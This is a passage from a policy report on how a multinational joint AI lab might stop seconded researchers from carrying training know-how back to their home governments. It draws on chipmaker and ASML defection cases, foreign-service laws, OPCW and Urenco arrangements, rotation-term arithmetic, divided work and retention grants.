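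TSMC could not observe what Liang said in a Korean classroom or laboratory. According to Taiwan's *CommonWealth Magazine*, it relied partly on a comparison of the two companies' chips, which found that each new generation of Samsung's looked more like TSMC's. That was suggestive, but competent engineers working on the same problem may reach similar answers. In 2014 Taiwan's intellectual property court nevertheless ordered Liang not to work for Samsung until the end of 2015, which was unusual because his non-compete had already expired. When the Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015, it had four months left, and Samsung was already selling phones with advanced 14-nanometre chips.

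Two years later Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which has state investors. In a resignation letter of December 2020, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC through five generations of technology in about three years, work that would take most companies ten. He was in a dispute with the board and had strong reason to present his record favorably, and he eventually stayed. Still, SMIC clearly valued his experience, and TSMC could no longer restrain him.

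The other case involves ASML, the Dutch company that is the only seller of machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. In December 2025 Reuters reported, in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips*, that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of such a machine in Shenzhen. The prototype produced the light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

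Some of the recruits were Chinese-born ASML retirees. One of them received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound he recognised other former ASML colleagues, who were also using false names. ASML's staff sign secrecy agreements, but Reuters found that the company had trouble enforcing them across borders and that European privacy law limited how far it could track former employees.

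In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment in an American court over stolen trade secrets. According to court documents that Reuters cited, the defendant went bankrupt and carried on in Beijing with Chinese government support. In this case, jurisdiction over the defendant, sufficient evidence and large damages were not enough to stop the work.

Company announcements named Liang publicly when he moved, so a non-compete that was still running would at least have been easy to apply. The engineers in Shenzhen are closer to the case a joint lab should worry about, because a government was hiding them. A non-compete is of little use if the former employer can't find out where someone works, and a state can hide that through the identity cards it issues.

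### Laws against working for foreign governments

Several states have decided that some skills are too sensitive to leave to private contracts.

Section 3073a of title 50 of the United States Code bars people who held certain intelligence posts from working on security matters for a foreign government, or for a company it controls, for 30 months after they leave. The ban is permanent for a short list of countries that includes China and Russia. The restrictions cover advice as well as employment, and a violation can bring up to five years in prison.

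Congress tightened these rules in 2022 after a case involving three former members of the American intelligence services or armed forces. They had worked for a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked phones and computers for the government there. In September 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution under existing laws on hacking and arms exports. The public knew about the operation mainly because a former member of the team had described it to Reuters in 2019. Although the Emirates were a friendly country, the United States could do nothing about the skills the three had already used.

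Australia passed the Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act in 2024, after reports that Western pilots had been training the Chinese air force. Former members of the armed forces and certain former defence staff now need a permit to work for a foreign military or government, and can face 20 years in prison if they work without one. The law exempts work for close allies such as the United States and Britain.

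Taiwan's laws are more relevant to AI because they cover civilian engineers. Since 2022, anyone who obtains trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for China or another foreign power has faced five to twelve years in prison under the National Security Act. A companion law requires people who work on these technologies with substantial government funding to get official permission before visiting mainland China, both during the work and for three years after they leave it. Officials can check whether an engineer had permission to travel without having to prove that the engineer intended to disclose secrets.

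China's new rules also restrict movement in the other direction, out of the country. The State Council's regulation on exit and entry took effect on 15 September 2026, and an English version appears in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Under Article 4, a Chinese citizen who breaks the rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security can be barred from leaving the country. For people who committed national security offences abroad, the ban lasts from six months to three years after their return. The article sets no maximum for technology offences. Article 6 requires officials to explain the decision and any means of appeal in writing, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

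Chinese authorities apparently stopped people from leaving the country even before the exit-and-entry regulation existed. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by Japan's trade-control centre CISTEC, mentions reports that China barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving in March, while Meta was trying to buy the company. CISTEC thinks Article 4 now gives such bans a clear legal basis, even where the person has broken no specific export law. Senior Chinese AI engineers had reportedly also been unable to travel abroad, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). China's internet regulator responded to public alarm by saying the regulation was aimed at people involved in illegal activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

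An exit ban is not a good model for a joint lab, even though it is the only one of these restraints that can stop know-how from leaving a country before anyone has used it elsewhere. If the host country stopped a secondee from leaving because of what they had learned, it would cause a diplomatic crisis, and few governments would lend their best researchers to a country that might not let them out.

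A member could also use an exit ban to stop its own citizens from returning to the lab after a holiday, perhaps because they knew too much about the home programme. A ban could keep former secondees from moving to a third country, which would help a coalition worried about outsiders. If researchers believed that going home meant never travelling again, some would presumably look for a way to stay at the lab.

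All of these laws exist to stop people from helping another state. The American and Australian laws don't prevent either government from employing its own former staff on whatever it likes, and China's exit rules keep skilled people inside China, where its home programme can use them. The laws therefore work against a joint lab that wants to stop researchers from taking its know-how back to their own governments.

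### What international organisations ask of their staff

International organisations have faced a milder version of this problem for decades, because they often entrust secrets to staff who later work for a member state.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors into chemical plants, where they may see commercial processes that a competitor would pay to know about. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex requires every staff member to sign an individual secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it.

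The annex also requires the director-general to investigate if someone discloses confidential information. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try them. Member states must cooperate with the investigation "to the extent possible" and support action against a proven breach. The organisation is not liable for what its staff reveal. A commission set up by the members considers disputes involving both a member state and the organisation.

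The annex is a useful start for a joint lab because it requires governments to help police former staff, which an organisation can't do alone. But it protects information, which an inspector can keep secret while working in an ordinary ministry job, whereas a researcher who helps to plan a training run can't avoid drawing on years of experience at the lab. The annex also leaves the duty to cooperate vague, and a government that had asked the inspector for the information would say that little was "possible".

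The European Union's rules for seconded national experts, civil servants whom member states lend to EU institutions, are weaker still. The Council's 2015 decision on such experts requires them to serve only the institution's interests during the secondment and forbids them to disclose information without permission, even after it ends. The institution can end the secondment of anyone who seriously breaks the rules, but that penalty is no threat to an expert who has already gone home.

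EU institutions can let experts take home what they learn about how the institutions work, because sharing that knowledge usually benefits everyone. A lab that wanted to keep a lead over its own members could not let returning staff share what they know so freely.

### When the next employer is the state

Suppose a secondee returns to a science ministry after three years at the joint lab. They have promised not to work on frontier training for six months, but the ministry puts them on the national model team after two months.

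The lab might never find out that a former researcher has breached an agreement by working for a ministry. The ministry has no reason to tell anyone, and the researcher could lose a security clearance or a career by doing so. If the project is secret, the lab will see no publications or job announcement. A private employer involved in a breach risks exposure by tax inspectors, journalists or disgruntled staff who can hire lawyers. A ministry faces some of the same risks, but it can also classify the whole project.

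If the lab did find out, it would have to choose a court. A judge in the researcher's own country could order them to stop, but the government could argue that the work was vital to national security, and many courts would be reluctant to reject that argument. A judge elsewhere could be more sympathetic to the lab but unable to enforce an order. The ministry could also claim state immunity, the principle that one country's courts do not normally try another country's government. Most countries withhold immunity in commercial disputes, so a state-owned AI company would be easier to sue than a weapons laboratory.

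The researcher is the easiest party to pursue but the wrong one, because although they signed the agreement, their government put them to work. Some states even legally require citizens to help the intelligence services. If a court ordered the researcher to pay damages, their government could quietly reimburse them. A court could also convict them in their absence, as a Dutch court did with A. Q. Khan, but their government might not send them back, just as Pakistan had no intention of returning Khan.

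By then a remedy would come too late in any case. A judge can order a company to delete a file or stop selling a product, but can't make an engineer forget which sixty experiments failed. After the first good training run, the engineer's colleagues will have learned much of this too. In Liang's case, the final ruling came more than four years after he joined Samsung. At that pace, a dispute over a six-month cooling-off period would last several times longer than the period itself.

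Criminal law doesn't solve this either. The United States prosecutes its former intelligence staff for helping foreign governments because the United States is the injured party. When a secondee breaks a promise to a joint lab, the lab is injured and the secondee's home state gains, and the prosecutor would be an official of the same government that had arranged the offence.

A promise from the individual is still worth having. Many returnees will work for universities or private companies, where the home government may be willing to enforce the rules, especially if it doesn't want one of its companies to start a quarrel with the other members. It will also usually want to stop returnees from taking their skills to a country outside the coalition. And a researcher who wants to keep the promise can show it to a manager who is pressing them to break it. The Michigan evidence suggests that people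 often obey such clauses without being sued. But it comes from private employment, and an engineer who fears a lawsuit from a former company may be much more afraid of their current government.

### A duty on the member state

Because a returnee's government controls the returnee's job, a joint lab should probably make that government responsible for enforcing the non-compete. Member governments could accept a treaty duty to keep each returnee out of certain posts until the cooling-off period ended, and to show that they had done so.

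They would need a register. The home government would report the employer, post and main project of every returnee in a cooling-off period, and update the entry when any of these changed. If the period lasted six months to a year, the register would hold only 50 to 100 names at a time, which a small office could manage. The secondment agreement would have to include the researcher's consent, because European privacy law could otherwise cause the lab the same trouble it caused ASML.

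The treaty would also have to say which posts were barred. It would be better to define them by the work involved than by job title, because a ministry could call somebody a "statistical adviser" and place them with the team training its largest model. The barred work could include designing or running training above a set amount of compute, choosing the experiments that lead up to it, and advising anyone who does either. The ban on advice matters because a returnee could be useful in an hour's conversation, but it would also be the hardest part for inspectors to check.

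| | Duty on the researcher | Duty on the member state |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see a breach? | Mostly the new employer | Other members, if they can inspect |
| Who decides the case? | A national court, often in the home state | A panel or commission that the members set up |
| Who pays for a breach? | One person | The government that benefited |
| What remedy is left? | Damages, or an order that comes too late | Suspension from the lab, lost access or forfeited money |
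| When does it work best? | When a private company hires the returnee | When a ministry or national laboratory employs the returnee |

Penalties on a state are easier to enforce than damages against a person, because the lab might already hold the means to impose them. It could hold part of each member's contribution as a deposit, or withhold access to its next model, without a foreign court's cooperation. The penalty still couldn't remove the know-how from the home programme, but it could outweigh what the state gained from the breach.

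Some penalties would hurt the lab as much as the offender. If one member supplied most of the secondees, suspending its secondments would leave the lab short of staff within months. The most powerful member might also block a penalty. Under Forethought's design, the United States could use its majority to defeat any ordinary vote to punish it. To prevent this, members could agree on fixed penalties in advance and let an independent panel decide whether a breach had occurred, with the accused state excluded from any vote. Large countries rarely like such arrangements, so the lab might have to choose between a strong rule and their membership.

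### Whether inspectors would notice a breach

Penalties will deter a government only if it thinks there is a fair chance of being caught. Suppose inspectors pick a fifth of the people on the register each quarter for an interview and a workplace visit, and that this exposes a breach half the time. The chance of catching a given returnee who breaks the rules is then 10 per cent a quarter, or 1 − 0.9^4 = 34 per cent over a year. To outweigh the government's gain from the breach on average, the penalty would have to be about three times as large as that gain.

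A larger breach would be much easier to catch. If a home programme put ten returnees to work for the whole year, and each one's chance of exposure was independent, the chance of inspectors exposing at least one would be 1 − 0.9^40, or about 99 per cent. The nuclear evidence suggests that groups can save a programme more time than individuals can, so a register would work best against the most harmful breaches.

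These figures probably overstate the inspectors' chances of catching a breach. A government that means to cheat will coach its researchers and prepare a believable office for them, as the false names in Shenzhen show. If a visit exposed a breach only one time in ten, the chance of catching a single returnee over a year would be about 8 per cent, and the penalty would have to be about 13 times the gain to deter cheating. With ten returnees, the chance of catching at least one would be about 55 per cent, or lower if one good cover story protected all ten.

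The search for weapons in Iraq shows how difficult it can be to interview scientists in private. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to speak in private to anyone they chose. Iraqi scientists at first refused to talk without an official present. By 7 March 2003, inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, according to the chief inspector, Hans Blix. Iraq was then under threat of invasion. A member of a joint AI lab would be under far less pressure to let its researchers speak freely, although its partners could learn something from a refusal.

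Inspectors could do better by starting with the computers. A secret training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and some of the people who operate the data centre may be bad at lying about it. If the lab's members already had the right to inspect large data centres, which the section on limiting the loss suggested they would need, inspectors could ask who had planned each big run and compare the answers with the register. They could also check the training code for methods the joint lab had never published. As TSMC found when it compared chips, a resemblance would suggest where the method came from but not prove it. A treaty panel could accept weaker evidence than a court deciding whether to imprison someone.

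That would still miss a returnee who really does spend six months on hospital software but has lunch once a week with a friend from the national model team. No contract or treaty is likely to prevent those conversations, and the friend, who already trains models, would know what to ask.

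## What rotation rules and divided work can and cannot do

A joint lab has more control over its researchers before they leave than afterwards. It can decide how long they stay and which parts of the work they see, and it can give them reasons not to go. These decisions affect how much know-how researchers take home, but also how quickly the lab works and which governments are willing to join.

### Short terms and long terms

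A rotation rule sets how long staff serve before someone must replace them. Shorter terms mean that more people return home, but each of them knows less.

Suppose the example lab always fills its 300 secondee posts, and that secondees learn quickly at first and more slowly later. After T years, each has learned a share 1 − e^(−T) of what the lab can teach. That is 63 per cent after one year, 95 per cent after three and nearly everything after six. It is convenient to count the skill that leaves in "full-skill equivalents", so that two people who have each learned half count as one. The number leaving each year is then

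(300 / T) × (1 − e^(−T))

| Length of term | Secondees going home each year | Full-skill equivalents going home each year | Full-skill equivalents at work in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 300 | 190 | 110 |
| 3 years | 100 | 95 | 205 |
| 6 years | 50 | 50 | 250 |

On these assumptions, longer terms are better for the lab. Moving from one-year to six-year terms cuts the skill researchers take home by almost three quarters and more than doubles the skill at work in the lab.

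Newcomers may learn much less than this in their first year, because they could spend most of it waiting for clearance and learning the lab's software. If useful learning starts only in the second year, one-year terms send home almost nothing, three-year terms about 86 full-skill equivalents a year, and six-year terms about 50. Terms of about two years are then the worst choice, sending home 95. One-year visits would be safe, but the lab would lose everyone just as they became useful, and governments that wanted trained people would have little reason to lend anybody.

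Adding up fractions of skill can also mislead, since ten people who have each learned a tenth of the work may all have learned the same tenth. Suppose only someone who has learned at least 90 per cent of the work can plan a large training run. Learning that much takes about 2.3 years at the original rate. One-year terms would then send home nobody who could plan such a run, while three-year terms would send home 100 people a year who could, and six-year terms 50. By this measure, a three-year term is close to the worst the lab could choose, although it is a natural length for a secondment.

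Long terms also delay the first departures. A lab that opened in 2027 and gave everybody six years would send few secondees home before 2033. If the most dangerous systems first became possible before then, nearly all the secondees would still be at the lab, which no cooling-off period could achieve. But some secondees would resign early, and few ministries would lend their best engineer for six years. The lab would also have to stagger the first contracts, or all 300 secondees would leave at about the same time.

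Permanent international staff leave much less often than secondees. At ITER's turnover rate, the example lab loses about 38 of its 700 non-seconded staff each year. That is between five and six per 100 posts, compared with 33 per 100 for secondees on three-year terms. If the lab made all 1,000 posts permanent, about 55 people would leave each year instead of 138, and some of those 55 would be retiring.

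Hiring permanent staff instead of taking researchers on loan is probably the simplest way to limit the loss of know-how, but it has drawbacks. A member that joined to train its own people would get few of them back. Permanent staff who did leave might go anywhere, including outside the coalition, because no home employer would be expecting them. Some good researchers would come on loan but would not give up a secure job at home.

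### The seven-year limit on chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has secrecy agreements that bind staff for five years after they leave, and it also limits how long they can stay. Since 1999 its rules have allowed most professional staff to serve a total of seven years. OPCW (2003) set their average turnover at one seventh a year.

That decision describes the OPCW as a "non-career organisation" but does not explain why it should be one. When members discussed relaxing the limit in 2023, most were in favour, but some opposed rehiring former staff because it "might further disadvantage under-represented regions", according to OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). This suggests that the limit appeals to some governments because every departure frees a post that one of their own nationals might fill.

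The OPCW has lost expertise because of its seven-year limit on service. Clingendael's *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (2017), from a Dutch research institute, warned that the constant turnover of experts made it harder to keep up with changes in chemistry. In 2023 alone, 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their seven years, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Their junior colleagues had gained less experience than usual because of the pandemic.

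The members have responded with a series of exceptions. In 2011 they extended the director-general's power to keep some staff for longer, which OPCW described as a "one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". Three years later they began to allow the rehiring of inspectors, and rehired inspectors may now fill up to a fifth of inspector posts for up to three years each. OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the limit might hamper the organisation's work and let up to ten staff at a time stay for up to three extra years. OPCW (2025) then allowed former staff to fill up to 20 posts for another seven-year term, normally after a break of at least three years. Given how many exceptions the members have made, the limit is probably too low for some jobs.

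The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) has a similar limit. In *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021), IRENA's director-general calculated that the agency would have to replace all 151 of its staff within ten years and would lose all its institutional memory. Keeping professional staff for longer would save about $4.2 million over the decade, about 2 per cent of what they cost. The director-general was arguing for longer service and so had a reason to stress the harm, but the small saving suggests that such a limit does more harm through lost expertise than through added expense.

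If the example lab applied a seven-year limit to its 700 other staff, 100 of them would leave each year instead of 38, all knowing nearly everything the lab could teach them. The OPCW can tolerate such departures because a former inspector who knows how to check a chemical plant does little harm at home and may help the government comply with the treaty. A lab might also welcome them if it were trying to help its member countries catch up, but if it were trying to stay ahead of those countries, it would be paying to train experts and then requiring them to leave.

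Such a lab could still limit how long people serve in jobs where turnover matters more than experience. Members might want the head of security to change every few years, for instance, so that no country holds the post for long. They would have less reason to rotate the engineers who manage training runs.

### What divided work protects

A lab can also split the work among small teams and apply need-to-know rules to each. This protects algorithmic secrets fairly well from people who don't work on them.

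AI Frontiers describes how a secret government AI project might divide work, in sealed buildings with few people allowed into more than one working area. It also reports that after Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data. The two-person rule makes it harder to steal files, but it doesn't limit what either person learns on the job.

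The protection weakens as more people go home to the same country. Suppose the lab divides the training process into ten parts, and each secondee sees only one of them. If the lab assigns people at random, n returnees will together have seen an average of 1 − 0.9^n of the parts. That is 65 per cent for ten returnees, 88 per cent for 20 and 96 per cent for 30. If a ministry could choose its people's posts, ten returnees would be enough to cover every part. In a lab with ten equal members and three-year terms, each member gets ten people back every year, so even with random assignment it would have people who had worked on nearly every part after two years.

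The lab could prevent this by assigning all of one country's secondees to the same two parts. That country would then learn only those two parts, however many secondees went home. But the lab would sometimes have to turn down the best engineer for a job because of where they came from. If one member supplied half the secondees, that member's secondees, half the total, would be crowded into a fifth of the work. Two members could also agree to exchange what their returnees knew.

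Even if researchers from all ten parts of the work returned to the same country, they might not know how the parts fit together. But someone at the lab has to know this to deal with failing training runs, and no rule can keep that person from learning the whole process.

The lab can choose who joins the parts together. If 30 of its 1,000 staff did this work, it could reserve those posts for permanent staff and place secondees in other posts. Secondees would still learn a great deal, but fewer would be able to go home and lead a large training run, as William Penney led the British bomb project after working at Los Alamos.

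This has its own risks. Each of the 30 would be worth more to a rival than anyone in a more open lab, and would do the lab more harm by leaving. Members would also ask which countries the 30 came from. If an American company did the development under contract, as Forethought proposes, most of the 30 might be its employees, and the United States would have the whole process while its partners had only pieces.

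### What divided work costs

No one has a good measure of how much need-to-know rules slow research, but the people running secret projects have taken the problem seriously. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required. Robert Oppenheimer still held a regular colloquium at Los Alamos where scientists from different groups discussed the laboratory's problems, because he thought this would help solve them faster.

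Delays in sharing information between teams could quickly add up. Suppose an experiment normally takes ten days, and a third of experiments need information from another team. If getting permission to share it adds six days, the average experiment takes 12 days, and the lab does ten months' work in a year. A rival that started 12 months behind but worked at the lab's normal pace, without these delays, would catch up in six years. If every experiment needed permission, the average would be 16 days, and the rival would catch up in two years and eight months.

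Divided work could do more harm than good for a lab worried mainly about countries outside the coalition. Its secondees mostly go home to member countries, so hiding methods from them does little to slow outsiders, while the delays to the lab's own work help outsiders catch up. Divided work makes more sense for a lab that fears its own members, but only if it delays their home programmes more than it delays the lab.

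Strict secrecy would also make recruiting harder. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers asked to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. Most secondees would not be so isolated, but people who joined to learn from the world's best researchers might be disappointed if they could talk to only a few of them.

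Divided work may also make dangerous results harder to spot. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a single project controlled by the US government. Each approach to safety research would have its own team, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly to discuss their results and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. This division is meant to try more ideas, and it depends on the teams sharing what they find.

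Hastings-Woodhouse also wants technical staff to report on their models at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and as soon as a model shows any worrying ability on a list. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. Strict need-to-know rules could undermine these reports, since an engineer who saw only one part of a model's training might not recognise a danger that came from several parts together.

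A joint lab's auditors and risk monitors would have a broad view of the project, and member governments would probably compete for those posts because each would want someone it trusted to check on the others. A returning auditor would know a lot about what the lab's models could do and where they had failed. That knowledge would be less useful to a home programme than experience of training models, but it would still help the programme decide which abilities to pursue.

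### Urenco's sealed centrifuges

A lab can go further and let its members use a technology without learning how to make it. Urenco, whose centrifuge plans A. Q. Khan stole from a Dutch contractor, has worked roughly this way since 2006.

In that year Urenco, the European uranium-enrichment company, began to share its centrifuge technology with the French company Areva. The two became equal owners of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which took over the design and manufacture of centrifuges. Urenco and Areva still competed to sell enrichment, but both bought their centrifuges from ETC.

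Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind this arrangement in Cardiff in 2005 (UK Government, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007). Owning part of ETC gives a shareholder no right to its classified information, but both shareholders are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need. A committee of the four governments supervises the collaboration and must agree unanimously before any of the technology leaves their territories. Each government has an agency that must report suspected leaks to the others and investigate them.

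Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) explain in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that enrichment plants are in principle "black boxes" to the companies that run them. In practice, ETC has shared limited design information with safety regulators and with the people who build the centrifuges. Even so, Urenco was supplying nearly 30 per cent of the world market by the end of 2012, so a company can run a very large enrichment business without access to its centrifuges' design secrets. Areva is a better example of this than Urenco, which had developed the technology itself for more than three decades before handing it over.

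In a joint AI lab, a small permanent organisation would train the models. Staff seconded by the members would run the finished models in sealed data centres, test them and adapt them for hospitals, ministries and companies. If the training organisation had 200 staff and the same turnover rate as ITER, about 11 people would leave each year. The seconded staff would go home knowing how to use advanced AI and keep a data centre running, which is useful for training but far from everything they would need to train a model.

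A model is harder to seal than a centrifuge because its users see its answers. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract sensitive information from it. Researchers had already recovered parts of one of OpenAI's models using only queries, and a member could also train its own model on the shared model's answers, a technique called distillation. The sealed design therefore protects training know-how better than it protects the model's abilities.

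Members would have to accept paying for something they could not learn to make. France accepted this for centrifuges when Areva wanted to replace its old enrichment plant as soon as possible. A country with an urgent need for AI might do the same, especially if the treaty guaranteed its supply as firmly as the Cardiff treaty guarantees the supply of centrifuges. A country that wanted to build its own researchers' skills would have much less reason to sign. Others might sign and later resent their dependence, as European governments did when American conditions on satellite launches pushed them to build Ariane.

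### Britain's request to Urenco

A British request has tested what such arrangements can prevent. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, and the future supply from the United States has become uncertain (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, 2026).

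The treaties leave Britain considerable freedom. The Treaty of Almelo, which set up the Urenco partnership in 1970, forbids the joint company to make weapon-grade uranium for bombs and forbids the member governments to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. But it does not stop Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, from building a separate military plant, because such a plant is not commercial. Neither this treaty nor the Treaty of Cardiff explicitly lets the partners refuse centrifuges to a member.

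The partners could still block the supply through their votes in ETC, but the panel thought this unlikely. The Dutch government told its parliament that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence. The Dutch government appeared to approve the request. Germany had not stated a position by July, and France was very unlikely to object, since its own submarines use fuel from a plant with ETC's centrifuges.

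Because the technology belongs to a joint company, Britain's partners have had a chance to object. They would have had less say if British engineers had gone home able to build the machines. But an important ally may still get what it wants despite objections. The wording of the treaty also matters, because if a joint AI lab's members promised only not to build rival commercial models, a defence ministry could lawfully put returning secondees to work on a military one.

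### Sensitive posts by nationality

A lab could also use nationality to decide who sees its secrets. The United States and the four European governments did this when ETC's centrifuges were due to go into new American plants. Their *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (UK Government, 2012) covers the secret data those plants would generate. People from outside the five countries may see the most sensitive category of American data only if all five governments consent in writing. People from the five countries still need clearance in their own country and approval from the American agency or its European counterpart.

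A joint lab could go further and give its most sensitive jobs only to people from countries that already have the knowledge. Inspection is the best candidate, because an inspector from a country without frontier AI companies might learn enough from examining a training run to help start a programme at home, while one from a country with such companies could do the same work and learn little that was new there.

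The rule works better for technologies that change slowly. A government that knew how to make an early atomic bomb in 1960 still knows how, but a country whose companies had the best training methods last year might learn a great deal from this year's, particularly if the lab had pooled several companies' secrets. The rule would also favour the countries with the most chips, where a returnee can do most to shorten the lab's lead. It would therefore suit a lab that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from reaching new countries, but would do little to prevent a race among the leading ones.

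Nationality is also a poor guide to where a researcher will work next. Many of the best AI researchers were born in one country, studied in another and now work in a third. AI Frontiers warns that, because so many of them come from China, a secret American project might be unable to complete background checks on a large fraction of the people it wanted to hire. The lab might do better to ask who employed a person before and who expects them back, which are better clues to where the know-how will go.

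Member governments whose nationals were excluded would probably object strongly. OPCW members argued for years about whether former staff could return to a handful of posts, partly because some regions already felt they had too few jobs there. An AI lab that barred most nationalities from its most important work would require a much larger concession from members. The excluded governments would also have to trust inspectors from the countries most able to use the lab against them.

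The lab could reduce this problem by separating what inspectors need to confirm from how it trains its models. An inspector from any member country could check how much compute a training run had used, or watch a test of the finished model, without seeing the training method. Only the few checks that required reading the code would need inspectors from countries that already had similar code.

### Reasons to stay

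The lab could try to persuade more researchers to stay, or at least to do harmless work at home, instead of hiding things from those who will leave. Western governments tried something similar when the Soviet Union collapsed. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Russian scientists' salaries plummeted and research funding dried up, which gave people with knowledge of weapons a reason to sell it. The United States and other governments paid many of them to do peaceful research.

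The exodus to hostile states that these governments feared never happened. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, found that few Russian weapon specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders and handymen. It is unclear how much the grants contributed to this. Carrigan points out that the programmes to re-employ weapon scientists made slow progress and many scientists emigrated to Western countries. States that wanted a bomb mostly relied on their own people, so they may have made fewer job offers than Western governments imagined.

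The best evidence on the grants themselves comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, in which Ball and Gerber used a survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists to test whether Western help reduced the risk. The survey ran from November 2002 to January 2003, according to a related paper, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*. About 20 per cent of the scientists said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so.

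That is encouraging, but saying one would consider a job is very different from taking it. The grants also were not given at random. Scientists who won them may have had stronger records and more foreign contacts, and so better alternatives to working in North Korea even without the money.

A joint lab could afford similar grants. Keeping 100 former secondees idle for a year would cost €30 million. For the same amount, the lab could pay 300 former secondees €100,000 each to do public safety research or test models, provided they stayed out of frontier training. They would keep up at least some of their skills, and the lab would get useful work.

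The Russian programmes had an easier task in one respect, because they were trying to keep scientists at home. A joint lab would often be trying to keep former secondees out of a programme that their own government wanted them to join. That government could outbid the grant or forbid people to accept it. Even in Russia the arrangement depended on official goodwill. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* describes how Russia eventually signalled that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center, a Moscow-based body founded in 1992 to discourage weapon scientists from taking their skills abroad. Grants are therefore more likely to keep a former secondee from moving to a country outside the coalition than from joining a programme at home, because the home government would usually want to prevent the move too.

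The lab could also offer some secondees permanent jobs. If 25 of the 100 who finished each year accepted, they would fill about two thirds of the vacancies among the other staff, and the skill going home would fall from about 95 full-skill equivalents a year to 71. Home employers would see this as poaching and might stop lending their best people. The lab could compensate them, perhaps by paying to train a replacement, but money might not satisfy a ministry that had lost its only expert in large training runs.

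For many researchers, the work itself would be the strongest reason to stay, because they would lose access to the lab's computers and best private models if they went home. That loss would matter most to people from countries with few chips, who could do the least to threaten the lab's lead. A secondee from a country with large data centres would have much less reason to stay.
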